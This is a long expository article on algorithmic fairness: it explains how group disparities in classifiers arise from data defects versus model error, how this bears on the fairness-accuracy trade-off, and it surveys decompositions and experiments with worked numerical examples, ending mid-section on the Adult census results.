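# Separating unfairness that comes from data from unfairness that comes from models, and what this means for the trade-off with accuracy

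## Group disparity, accuracy and the trade-off between them

Algorithmic fairness is the area of machine learning research that studies automated decisions whose outcomes or quality differ between demographic groups. Lenders, courts, hospitals and employers use software that sorts people into two classes, such as likely or unlikely to repay a loan. This software often approves a smaller share of one group than of another, or makes more mistakes about that group. A much-discussed example is COMPAS, a program that US judges use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) cites an investigation which found that COMPAS was more likely to give a higher risk score to African-American offenders than to white offenders with the same profile.

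Engineers have many ways to shrink such differences between groups, but doing so often lowers the software's measured accuracy. Many researchers treat this fairness-accuracy trade-off as unavoidable, but whether it is depends a good deal on the source of the difference. The training data may misdescribe one group, or the model may handle accurate data badly.

### How a classifier learns

A binary classifier is a function that takes a person's features, written X, and returns 1 or 0. For a loan, the features might be income, debts and years in the current job. The label Y is the answer the classifier should give, here 1 for people who repay and 0 for people who default. The group attribute A marks membership in a demographic group and may or may not be an input to the classifier. A distribution over X, A and Y gives the frequency of each combination in some population.

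A learning algorithm searches for its classifier inside a hypothesis class, a set of functions that the designer fixes before looking at the data. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of predicting from colour and softness whether a papaya is tasty. The hypothesis class contains every rectangle in the colour-softness plane, and each rectangle classifies papayas inside it as tasty and those outside it as not tasty. Empirical risk minimization picks the rectangle that misclassifies the smallest share of the papayas already eaten. In general, it returns the function h in the class H with the lowest average loss on the training data. For plain classification, this average is the fraction of examples where the prediction h(x) differs from the label y.

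The error that matters is the classifier's error on new examples. Learning theory relates it to the error on the training examples by assuming that those examples are drawn independently from the same distribution on which the classifier will later be used. Given enough examples and a suitable class of functions, the chosen function then has an error close to the lowest that any function in the class can reach. But if every function in the class fits the population poorly, the chosen function will too, and if the training examples come from a different distribution, the guarantee no longer holds.

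If any classifier is allowed, the most accurate is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which predicts 1 for features x whenever P(Y = 1 | X = x) is at least one half. If 70 of every 100 applicants with the same features repay, it approves all 100 and is wrong for 30 of them. No classifier using only those features can do better, because they don't distinguish the applicants who repay from those who don't. The noise is this remaining error averaged over the population, not errors in record-keeping. It depends on the features, so a more informative feature can lower it.

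### Four measures on one small table

Suppose a lender's classifier has judged 100 people in each of two groups, and that the truth about every one of them is known.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive (would repay) | 50 | 50 |
| True positives (would repay, approved) | 45 | 30 |
| False negatives (would repay, rejected) | 5 | 20 |
| False positives (would default, approved) | 5 | 5 |
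| True negatives (would default, rejected) | 45 | 45 |
| True positive rate | 45/50 = 0.90 | 30/50 = 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 5/50 = 0.10 | 5/50 = 0.10 |
| Positive decision rate | 50/100 = 0.50 | 35/100 = 0.35 |
| Error rate | 10/100 = 0.10 | 25/100 = 0.25 |

A group disparity is the difference between the groups in some chosen quantity, so its size depends on which row of the table is compared. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions, and here the gap is 0.15. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, which means that people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. That gap is 0.30. Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates as well. The classifier violates it only because the true positive rates differ. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced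 both equal opportunity and equalized odds. The gap in error rates is 0.15, and *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) lists the requirement that it be zero as "equality of accuracy". In practice, people usually require only that the disparity stay below some tolerance, often written δ.

Two of the gaps both equal 0.15 only because of the numbers chosen for the example. A group's error rate is the share of its members who are actually positive (the base rate) times one minus the true positive rate, plus the remaining share times the false positive rate. In the table, both groups have the same base rate and the same false positive rate, so each missed good applicant raises the error rate and lowers the rate of positive decisions by the same amount. When base rates are unequal, the gaps can differ. If a classifier makes no errors, and 50 people in group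 A but only 30 in group B can repay, the gaps in error rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are all zero, while the gap in positive decisions is 0.20.

Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out even the perfect predictor. They add that a lender could satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. Their own criteria have a different weakness, because computing a true positive rate requires knowing who is truly positive. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, give the example of redlining, in which American lenders marked qualified Black applicants as likely defaulters. Equal opportunity computed on such records reproduces their errors. Demographic parity does not use labels, so wrong labels cannot distort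 the measurement, though they may still affect the classifier.

### Why a constraint cannot help on its own distribution

The classifier in the table is right about 165 of 200 people, an accuracy of 0.825. Suppose a regulator requires equal opportunity, and the lender knows only each person's group and the classifier's original decision. Hardt and colleagues showed that the best response is to change some decisions at random within a group. Here, the change that loses the least accuracy is to withdraw approval from a random third of the 50 approved people in group A. This lowers group A's true positive rate to 0.60 and overall accuracy to about 0.76. Raising group B's rate to 0.90 instead would mean approving three quarters of its 65 rejected applicants, chosen at random. Because 45 of those 65 would default, accuracy would fall further, to about 0.73.

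Some loss of this kind follows whenever the most accurate classifier violates the constraint, and the reason is elementary. A fairness constraint removes functions from the hypothesis class and adds none. The best member of a smaller set cannot beat the best member of the larger set that contains it:

max { accuracy(h) : h in H, disparity(h) ≤ δ } ≤ max { accuracy(h) : h in H }

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, formulate fair classification as finding the classifier with the lowest error among those that meet the constraints. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) defines a trade-off as existing when the inequality is strict for some level of the constraint. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the curve that shows the highest attainable accuracy at each permitted level of disparity, and researchers have recently tried to measure it.

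The inequality need not be strict. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) shows that if the Bayes-optimal classifier already keeps its disparity within the tolerance, the constraint does not reduce accuracy. Otherwise, the best fair classifier still compares P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a) with a cut-off, but the cut-off moves away from one half by a different amount in each group. For demographic parity, the shift is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population, according to the formula used in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026). The cut-off moves further in a small group because fewer decisions have to change there to move the approval rate by one percentage point. The first decisions to change are for people with a probability near one half, about whom the classifier was close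 to guessing, so the first steps towards parity reduce accuracy less than the later ones.

How much accuracy is lost by reducing group disparity depends on how far the features that predict the label also predict the group. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, express this loss in terms of how closely the probability of a positive label aligns with the probability of group membership, each given the features. If the two probabilities rise and fall together, a classifier's predictions can hardly stop varying with the group without losing much of their accuracy.

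All of this compares the best constrained classifier with the best unconstrained one. A deployed system may be neither, and if it is well below the frontier, it can become both fairer and more accurate.

### Why it can help on another distribution

So far we have used a single distribution both to find a classifier and to evaluate it, but in practice there are two. The target distribution is the population, with correct labels, on which the classifier is meant to perform well. The observed distribution is the one the training data come from, including any errors. The two differ if, for instance, the recorded labels are wrong more often in one group (label bias) or some people are more likely than others to enter the data (sampling bias). Test data usually come from the same records as the training data, so the accuracy that researchers report is agreement with recorded labels, as Cooper and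 Abrams stress.

The inequality above is guaranteed only on the distribution that the algorithm optimizes. If h is the most accurate classifier on the observed distribution and g is the most accurate one that satisfies the constraint there, g cannot be more accurate than h on observed data, but it may be more accurate on the target distribution.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) presents a model in which a fairness constraint can improve accuracy on the target distribution. Suppose the best classifier on that distribution would approve 90 applicants from group B, of whom 60 are truly positive and 30 are not. If only a third of the positives remain in the training data, it contains 20 positives and 30 negatives with these features, and empirical risk minimization rejects them all. Under the equal opportunity constraint, a classifier that rejects every positive applicant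 in group B must also do so in group A, where the data are sound and this would cause many more errors. Approving the group B applicants therefore produces fewer training errors overall, and it is also the correct decision on the target distribution. The result rests on strong assumptions, including equal base rates and equal noise in the two groups, and Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal base rates may not be realistic everywhere. Still, it refutes the general belief that a fairness constraint must reduce accuracy.

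### What a trade-off is relative to

A claim that increasing fairness reduces accuracy is incomplete unless it specifies the distribution used for scoring, the fairness measure, the features and the hypothesis class. Changing any of these can shrink, remove or create a trade-off.

*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) proves that there are always ideal distributions on which the best accuracy and the best fairness coincide, even when the same classifier shows a trade-off on the given data. The proof does not establish whether the real population resembles one of those distributions, which is harder to show.

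The choice of measure matters because demographic parity conflicts with perfect prediction when base rates differ, while equalized odds never does. *Embracing Contradiction* goes further and claims that matching error rates often lowers accuracy little or not at all. That is too optimistic as a general rule, since equalizing the true positive rates in the lender's table by adjusting decisions lowered accuracy by almost seven percentage points.

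Adding features can reduce disparity and improve accuracy at the same time. If the lender had found a new feature that identified 15 more of the good applicants in group B, the gap in true positive rates would have closed and accuracy would have risen to 0.90. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in property tax assessment, using data on 26 million house sales from 95% of US counties. Adding property characteristics to their simulated assessment models improved accuracy in most cases, and gains in accuracy and fairness came together over 99% of the time. Their fairness measure is whether owners of cheap homes pay proportionally more tax, not a gap between demographic groups. Current assessments are also poor enough to leave plenty of room to improve both accuracy and fairness. The paper leaves open whether better models would eventually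 reach a point where improving one means worsening the other.

The hypothesis class matters even with perfect data. Mehrabi and colleagues mention HbA1c, a blood measurement used to diagnose diabetes, whose levels differ in complicated ways across ethnicities and genders. If every classifier in the class applies the same rule to everybody, fitting one group may mean misjudging another. Separate rules for each group avoid this problem, but they require a classifier that uses the group attribute, which can amount to disparate treatment, the open use of a protected trait in a decision.

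By contrast, the theoretical paper *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) argues that the tension is a general property of learning from heterogeneous populations. It derives this for a single measure, the ratio between two groups' risks. However, its bounds apply to guarantees made in advance for every possible distribution, so there could still be no trade-off in a particular population such as the house sales.

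### Two questions

The lender's table does not show what caused the gap. Group B's true positive rate of 0.60 could come from a training set that recorded many of the group's good borrowers as defaulters, or that included few of them. The features may reveal less about group B. The hypothesis class may suit group A better, or the training procedure may have enlarged a small difference. Hardt and colleagues proved more generally that situations calling for different judgements about fairness can produce identical joint statistics of prediction, label and group, so no test that uses only those statistics can distinguish them.

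How can we divide a disparity into a part that comes from the data and a part that comes from the model? Does correcting either part, or both, remove the trade-off between fairness and accuracy?

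## Which disparities count as coming from the data

How much of a disparity comes from the data depends on what counts as a defect in the data. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, show the difficulty with two hypothetical engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, so she collects more pictures of women, and the gap shrinks. Her colleague's model scores female job candidates lower than male ones, so he also adds many more women to his data, but the gap stays the same. The smile detector's training data had included too few women, whereas the hiring model was trained on human ratings that undervalued women, and the added ratings repeated that error because they came from the same source.

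Suresh and Guttag conclude that "biased data" covers too many problems to be a useful diagnosis. People use the phrase for wrong labels, skewed samples, features that are missing or less informative about one group, and accurate records of unequal conditions. Data with some of these problems can still describe the target population accurately.

### Four meanings of "biased data"

A label is wrong when it records something other than the outcome the classifier should predict. Courts want to know who commits crimes, but their records show whom the police arrested. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the labels misrepresent that group's conduct, which is called label bias. A label can be wrong even when the record itself is accurate. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) discusses an algorithm that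 was meant to direct the sickest patients in the United States to extra care but predicted their medical costs instead. Cost was a poor measure of health, and large racial disparities in enrolment followed. The paper adds that a hospital or insurer may want to predict exactly that cost, so whether the label is wrong depends on the chosen target.

Skewed sampling can make a dataset misrepresent the population even when every record is correct, because the records appear in the wrong proportions. About 45% of the images in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag report that a classifier trained on it is worse at recognizing a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India. A group can also have too few records without any skew. If it makes up 5% of both the population and the data,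 its share is correct, but a model may still learn too little about it.

Past decisions also filter data. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by competent women and hires only those with below-average interviews. The firm's records then understate what female applicants can do. Filtering can also make a group look better than it is. If judges release Black defendants only when the risk is especially low, the Black defendants in the release records will be safer than the white ones, and Rambachan and colleagues explain that an algorithm trained on those records would learn this pattern.

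A feature can misrepresent what it is meant to measure, or an informative feature can be missing. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives an example of the first problem, using "days worked in the past three years" as a measure of job stability. The count may be correct, but it understates the stability of women who took maternity leave. An example of the second is an employer who knows which high school applicants attended, but not their grades, and so cannot pick out those who did well at a poor school. The data still describe the population correctly as far as they go, but the missing feature adds noise, and adds more of it for the group whose members the remaining features fail to tell apart.

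Finally, data can accurately describe a world that people object to. In 2018, 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies were women, and an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would match the facts. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias and stress that it exists even with perfect sampling and measurement. Whether a model should reproduce the pattern is a value judgement.

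The same case can fall under two of these headings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats Amazon's abandoned hiring tool as a case where the training data accurately recorded an unjust world. Kleinberg and colleagues mention the tool while discussing a firm whose algorithm learns from its managers' past choices. Such choices accurately record whom the managers hired, but many may be wrong as labels of who would have done the job well. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which uses a similar four-way division, adds that a skewed sample can produce the same correlations as unequal conditions, so telling the two apart depends on prior assumptions.

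### A formal model of corruption

Label bias and sampling bias can both be written as a procedure that damages good data. In Blum and Stangl's model, examples come from the target distribution with their true labels, and group A's examples stay as they are. Each positive example from group B stays in the training data with probability β and otherwise disappears. Each positive that remains then has its label changed to negative with probability ν. Suppose that group B has 50 positives and 50 negatives, that β is 0.6 and that ν is 0.2. On average, this happens:

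| Group B | Labelled positive | Labelled negative | Total | Observed base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True population | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| After dropping positives | 30 | 50 | 80 | 0.375 |
| After relabelling | 24 | 56 | 80 | 0.30 |

Dropping shrinks the group but leaves only true labels. Relabelling keeps the group's size and makes six labels false. If group A has the same true base rate of 0.50, the data now show a gap of 0.20 that does not exist in the population. In general, a true base rate π becomes

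πβ(1 − ν) / (πβ + 1 − π)

Many combinations produce the same observed base rate. It is again 0.30 with no dropping and ν at 0.4, and also when the true rate is 0.30 and the records are sound.

A distorted base rate does not always distort the classifier. Blum and Stangl assume that a person's true label contradicts the Bayes-optimal classifier with the same probability, η, everywhere. Among the group B applicants whom that classifier would approve, the share of true positives is therefore 1 − η. After the corruption, the labelled positives among them amount to (1 − η)β(1 − ν), and the labelled negatives to η + (1 − η)βν. As before, empirical risk minimization rejects them all once the negatives outnumber the positives, which happens when

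(1 − η)β(1 − 2ν) < η

With β at 0.6 and ν at 0.2, the classifier rejects everyone in group B when η is above about 0.26. Below that value, given enough data, the corruption does not change the classifier's decisions.

The model is deliberately simple. Blum and Stangl also consider a version in which negatives can disappear, and *ProbLog4Fairness* allows label errors in both directions. But β and ν depend only on group and true label, so they only roughly describe the manager who selects women by their interviews.

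### Splitting the gap in a screening rule

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) starts from the finished algorithm and works backwards. It covers screening rules, which score applicants so that an employer or college can select those with the highest scores. An appendix splits the gap in average scores between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group into four parts.

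Let x be a complete description of an applicant, and f(x) the applicant's true productivity. Let p(x) and q(x) be the shares of the advantaged and disadvantaged groups that fit the description x. For any function v, the difference between the groups' averages is

D(v) = Σ [p(x) − q(x)] v(x), summed over all x

D(f) is then the real gap in productivity, which Kleinberg and colleagues call structural disadvantage. The designer departs from f in three steps. First, the algorithm predicts a measured outcome g instead of f. Second, its input is only a reduced description r(x), so it has to score people with some function h of r(x). Third, it has to estimate h from training data, which yields a function t. The gap in the final scores is D(t∘r), where t∘r means applying r first and then t.

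To split this gap, subtract and add D(h∘r), then do the same with D(g) and D(f), and group the terms:

D(t∘r) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h∘r) − D(g)] + [D(t∘r) − D(h∘r)]

The sum telescopes because every intermediate quantity is added once and subtracted once. The three brackets are the contributions of the choice of outcome, the choice of inputs and the training procedure, and any of them can be negative. The identity needs no assumptions, so it holds for any such algorithm.

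Suppose a data-entry firm has 100 male and 100 female applicants from two colleges, North and South. Fast typists produce 80 units and slow ones 30. The firm trains its algorithm on managers' ratings, which equal output except that managers take ten points off anyone from South. The algorithm's only input is the applicant's college. In the past the firm hired mostly weak candidates from South, so the average South rating in its records is 38, although the average among all South applicants would be 44.

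| Applicants | Men | Women | True output (f) | Rating (g) | Best score from college alone (h) | Trained score (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, North | 60 | 16 | 80 | 80 | 68 | 68 |
| Slow, North | 20 | 4 | 30 | 30 | 68 | 68 |
| Fast, South | 8 | 40 | 80 | 70 | 44 | 38 |
| Slow, South | 12 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 44 | 38 |
| Men's average | | | 64 | 62 | 63.2 | 62 |
| Women's average | | | 58 | 50 | 48.8 | 44 |
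| Gap in scores | | | 6 | 12 | 14.4 | 18 |
| Gap in hiring rates | | | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Of the final 18-point gap, 6 points come from structural disadvantage, 6 from the outcome, 2.4 from the inputs and 3.6 from training. The inputs widen the gap because women at each college are more likely than men to be fast, and an algorithm given only the college cannot account for this.

The last row shows that average scores alone do not determine who is hired. It assumes that the firm hires the 100 highest scorers and breaks ties at random. The inputs add the least to the gap in scores but the most to the gap in hiring. The training error adds 3.6 points to the gap in scores, but no woman loses a job because of it, since everyone from North already scored higher than everyone from South.

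Structural disadvantage corresponds to accurate records of unequal conditions, the outcome term to wrong labels, and the input term to missing or uninformative features. The training term mixes data problems with model problems. Kleinberg and colleagues include both skewed training samples and designers who optimize badly, although they say that a skewed sample is a problem with the data. The identity therefore does not separate data from model. One could split the training term again by inserting the scores that the same procedure would learn from a representative sample. In the invented case, this would attribute all 3.6 points to the sample.

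Rambachan and colleagues later published a version with three terms: differences in base rates, in measurement error and in estimation error. They argue that better training data and a better proxy for the outcome can reduce the measurement and estimation terms, while the difference in base rates may call for policies that change people's circumstances. In the data-entry firm, each term is 6 points.

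### Label bias compared with under-representation

The identity does not show which defects are large in practice. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared two defects, underrepresentation and label bias, by deliberately introducing them into seven real data sets. The five tabular sets were Adult (income), Compas (reoffending), Crime (violent crime in US communities), Folktables (employment) and German (credit), and the two medical image sets were NIH (chest X-rays) and Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions). In one series of experiments, they removed 0, 20, 80 or 100% of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In another, they changed the same percentages of that group's positive labels to negative. They left the test data unchanged and repeated every training run ten times.

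The table gives the average true positive rate of the disadvantaged group, for logistic regression on the records and neural networks on the images.

| Data set and disadvantaged group | No corruption | Whole group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Adult, unmarried or divorced | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
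| Compas, African-American | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Crime, not white | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Folktables, not white | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| German, aged 25 or under | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| NIH, women | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, dark skin | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

Flipping a fifth of the positive labels lowered the rate in every row, while removing the group altogether raised it in four of the eight rows. The gap between groups mostly followed the same pattern. In Adult, the gap between men and women rose from 0.08 to 0.21 when the training data contained no women, and to 0.55 when all women's positive labels were flipped.

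Compas is an exception. With all labels flipped, its gap was 0.15, slightly below the original 0.17, because the true positive rate of white defendants had also fallen, from 0.85 to 0.22. Ceccon and colleagues attribute this to proxies, features from which a model can infer the group. Their classifiers did not receive the group attribute. In Adult, Crime and NIH, the other features predict the group almost perfectly, so a model can learn the false labels' pattern for one group only. In Compas they predict it much less well, and the model became harsher on both groups. A different model, a support vector classifier, ended with a gap of zero on Compas because its true positive rate was zero in both groups. A small gap in true positive rates therefore does not prove that the labels were sound.

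Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers overemphasize under-representation in training data, but warn that this is no excuse to neglect inclusion. Their experiments support a narrower claim, about the effect of having few examples from a group. They removed people regardless of label, which left the group's base rate unchanged, whereas Blum and Stangl's β removes only positives. Label-dependent sampling of that kind could do much more harm. The study's most striking result is also uncertain. In six of eight cases with a fifth of the labels flipped, leaving the disadvantaged group out entirely produced a smaller gap than including it, but in five of those six the difference was smaller than its standard deviation. The test data were left unaltered, but they are random samples of the original records, which may themselves contain label bias.

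The study also proposes describing a data set with a "data bias profile" of three measures: how much the groups' shares of the data differ, how much a classifier's ability to rank positives above negatives differs between groups, and how easily one can infer the group from other features. Ceccon and colleagues set no thresholds for these measures, which so far serve only to compare data sets.

### Unequal performance on representative data

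*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why removing people regardless of label might do little damage. If inclusion in the data depends only on group, the relation between features and label within each group stays the same, so the best predictor for the sample is also the best for the population, provided it can take group into account. This is no longer guaranteed when inclusion depends on both group and label, as it does with β.

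But Pfohl and colleagues mainly study data without such defects. They show that even a Bayes-optimal model, with unlimited representative data, will generally perform differently across groups. Many auditors, however, compute a model's accuracy separately for each group and treat a difference as evidence of unfairness.

For example, suppose that 95% of borrowers with steady incomes and 40% of those with irregular incomes repay their loans, whichever group they belong to. Group A has 80 steady and 20 irregular earners, and group B has 20 steady and 80 irregular. If income type is the only feature, the most accurate classifier for each group approves the steady earners and rejects the rest. It makes 12 errors in group A and 33 in group B. Its true positive rate is 76/84, or 0.90, in group A and 19/51, or 0.37, in group B. These gaps appear even though the records are accurate and the sample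 is representative.

In this situation, called covariate shift, the groups differ in their features, but people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label, whatever their group. Pfohl and colleagues suggest comparing each group with the whole population, reweighted to have that group's mix of features. When all borrowers are reweighted to match group B's mix of incomes, their error rate is 0.33, the same as group B's, so the mix of incomes accounts for the whole difference in error rates.

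Which error rates to compare between groups depends on how the data is structured. If a disease is more common in one group but produces the same symptoms in both, a model that uses only symptoms will have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in each group, even if its overall error rate differs between them. Adding each patient's group as an input should make the model more accurate, but its true positive and false positive rates will then generally differ between groups.

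Reweighting by features also fails to explain a gap when people with the same features have different chances of the outcome depending on their group. Pfohl and colleagues tested this on US census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. Features explained more of the performance differences between groups in predicting an income above $50,000 than in predicting enrolment in public health insurance. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity to the inputs improved predictions for nearly every group.

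An optimal model can still do harm. The lender in the example turns away 32 people in group B who would have repaid. A feature that distinguished them from the 48 who would have defaulted would help group B far more than group A. Whether the data is to blame for the gap depends partly on whether the lender could have collected that feature.

Passing the reweighted comparison also does not show that a model is good. A classifier that rejects everyone misclassifies 95% of steady earners and 40% of irregular earners in both groups, so it passes, as the optimal classifier does. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot necessarily distinguish errors due to a poorly fitted model from errors that even the best predictor would make.

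## Splitting a gap in error rates into noise, statistical bias and variance

A table of error rates does not show whether errors come from a badly fitted model or from an outcome that is hard to predict. To separate the two, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, proposed using a standard statistical method to divide each group's prediction error into noise, statistical bias and variance. They did not address faulty records, so they measured error against the recorded labels, and the noise term can include undetected label bias.

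### Error at a single point

Suppose we draw many training sets of the same size from the same population and train a classifier on each with the same algorithm. Some of these classifiers might approve a particular loan applicant while others reject her. The main prediction is the decision that most of them reach. The optimal prediction is the Bayes-optimal classifier's prediction for someone with her features and group.

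Noise, N, is the probability that a person's true label differs from the optimal prediction. Statistical bias, B, is 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal one and 0 if they agree. Variance, V, is the share of classifiers whose prediction differs from the main one.

When the task is to predict a number and the loss is squared error, the main prediction is the average prediction and the three terms simply add up. Yes-or-no decisions need corrections. Let q be the share of classifiers that make the optimal prediction. These are wrong with probability N, and the rest are wrong with probability 1 − N, so the expected error is

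qN + (1 − q)(1 − N) = (2q − 1)N + (1 − q)

If the main prediction is optimal, 1 − q equals V. If it is not, 1 − q equals 1 − V. One formula covers both cases:

expected error = (2q − 1)N + B + cV, where c is 1 if B = 0 and −1 if B = 1

Variance reduces the error wherever most classifiers differ from the optimal prediction, because a classifier that disagrees with the majority there predicts optimally. Noise can also reduce the error in these cases, since an unpredictable outcome sometimes matches a prediction that isn't optimal.

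### From one applicant to a gap between groups

Averaging each term over the members of a group, with the corrections included, gives that group's expected error rate. The theorem of Chen and colleagues follows by subtraction:

gap = | (N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B) |

The decomposition holds for gaps in overall error, false positive rates, false negative rates and mean squared error. It does not cover gaps in the rate of positive decisions, because that rate is computed without labels. For false negative rates, the average includes only people who are truly positive, and the noise for each person is 1 if the optimal classifier would reject them and 0 otherwise.

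The terms can offset one another. In this invented example, each group has 100 applicants, and the optimal decision is to approve all of them.

| | Share who repay | Approved by | Noise term | Statistical bias | Variance term | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, all 100 | 0.80 | 100% of classifiers | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Group B, 80 salaried | 0.90 | 90% of classifiers | 0.08 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
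| Group B, 20 self-employed | 0.90 | 10% of classifiers | −0.08 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.82 |
| Group B, average | 0.90 | | 0.048 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.308 |
| A minus B | | | 0.152 | −0.20 | −0.06 | −0.108 |

The lender's error rate is about 11 percentage points higher for group B than for group A. Statistical bias and variance alone would produce a gap of 26 points, but group A's repayments are harder to predict, which offsets more than half of that gap.

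If the lender adopts a more flexible model that treats the self-employed like the salaried, group B's error rate falls to 0.18, slightly below group A's. If the lender also gathers enough data to eliminate variance, it falls to 0.10. The gap is then 10 points, nearly as large as at the start, but group A now has the higher error rate. Neither group's error rate has risen, and the remaining gap comes entirely from noise.

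### A remedy for each term

A difference in noise calls for more informative features. A difference in statistical bias suggests that the hypothesis class is too rigid to fit both groups, as when a straight line approximates a curve well only in the region where one group is concentrated. A difference in variance calls for more samples, especially from the group with fewer.

Variance comes from both the data and the model, because it depends on how many examples the algorithm receives and how strongly it reacts to each one. The lender could reduce it by collecting more data, or by switching to a simpler model and accepting more statistical bias. Chen and colleagues encountered this trade-off between statistical bias and variance in preliminary tests, when they trained a separate classifier for each group. This should let each classifier fit its group better, but error rose in both groups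 because each classifier had fewer examples to learn from.

A flaw in the data can also appear as statistical bias. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) analyses a linear regression in which random measurement error affects everyone's features equally. The error flattens the fitted line, which pulls predictions towards the population average, so a group whose average is far from the population's receives worse predictions. Under Chen and colleagues' decomposition, part of this loss is statistical bias, because the optimal prediction can use group membership and the fitted line does not. A more flexible model or better measurements would help.

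### What unequal noise rules out

Chen and colleagues also proved that if the Bayes-optimal classifier has different error rates in the two groups, no learning algorithm can have an expected gap of zero unless it adds statistical bias or variance, or is given new information.

To prove it, suppose that an algorithm has no statistical bias and no variance at any point. Every classifier it produces then makes the optimal prediction for everyone, so each group's error rate equals its noise. The two groups' noise levels differ by assumption, so the gap is not zero. An algorithm with a zero gap must therefore make some predictions that are not optimal, unless new features change the noise.

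In the example, the repaired classifier is wrong about 20% of group A and 10% of group B. Group A's rate is already the lowest possible with these features, so the lender can equalize the two rates only by making more mistakes about group B, for instance by rejecting one in eight group B applicants at random. Such randomized corrections, like the one Hardt and colleagues proposed, add variance to one group. Chen and colleagues consider them unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

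The proposition applies fully only to a classifier that is already close to optimal, and the lender's was not at first. Even when noise is equal across groups, their error rates may differ because statistical bias or variance may still differ.

### Estimating the three terms

Bootstrapping imitates drawing new training sets by resampling the available data with replacement. Training a classifier on each resampled set and measuring how much the predictions vary gives an estimate of the variance in each group.

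Noise and statistical bias are much harder to measure, because both depend on the unknown optimal prediction. Some methods compute upper and lower bounds on the Bayes error, which is the average noise in a population. One method uses how often a person's nearest neighbours in the data have a different label. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without assumptions about the distribution, no such estimate is guaranteed to approach the true value at any known rate. Newer methods of estimating the best achievable accuracy also rely on assumptions.

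Learning curves offer another route. A learning curve plots error against the number of training examples, and Chen and colleagues assume that for large samples each group's curve follows a power law:

error in group a = α_a · n_a^(−β_a) + δ_a

Here n_a is the number of examples from the group. The first term shrinks as n_a grows. The constant δ_a is the error that would remain with unlimited data, which consists of noise and statistical bias. Fitting the curve to subsamples of a data set and extending it gives a forecast of how much collecting more data would reduce the error. The difference between the two groups' curves is called the discrimination learning curve.

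That difference may not shrink steadily as the sample grows. Two power-law curves can cross twice, so which group has more errors may change twice. The intercepts are also hard to estimate. In a synthetic test where Chen and colleagues knew the true noise, curves fitted to small samples estimated it poorly.

Comparing two models on the same data cancels the noise for squared error, so any change in the gap comes from statistical bias and variance, as Chen and colleagues argue. Their argument can fail for yes-or-no decisions, because the noise term then includes the factor 2q − 1, which depends on the learning algorithm, as their appendix notes. In the lender's example, group B's noise term rose from 0.048 to 0.10 as the classifier improved, although the applicants were the same.

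Some auditing tools use "bias" and "variance" for other quantities. *FairTree* (2026), a method for finding subgroups that a model serves badly, attributes a gap to bias or variance if the difference in one is at least 1.5 times the difference in the other. Its variance is the spread of a single model's prediction errors within a group. This spread includes noise, so a high value does not by itself mean that more samples would help.

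### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues applied the method to three data sets. On the Adult census data, they trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They did not include gender as an input. The classifier missed 45% of the high-earning women and 39% of the high-earning men, and it wrongly predicted a high income for 3% of the lower-earning women and 11% of the lower-earning men.

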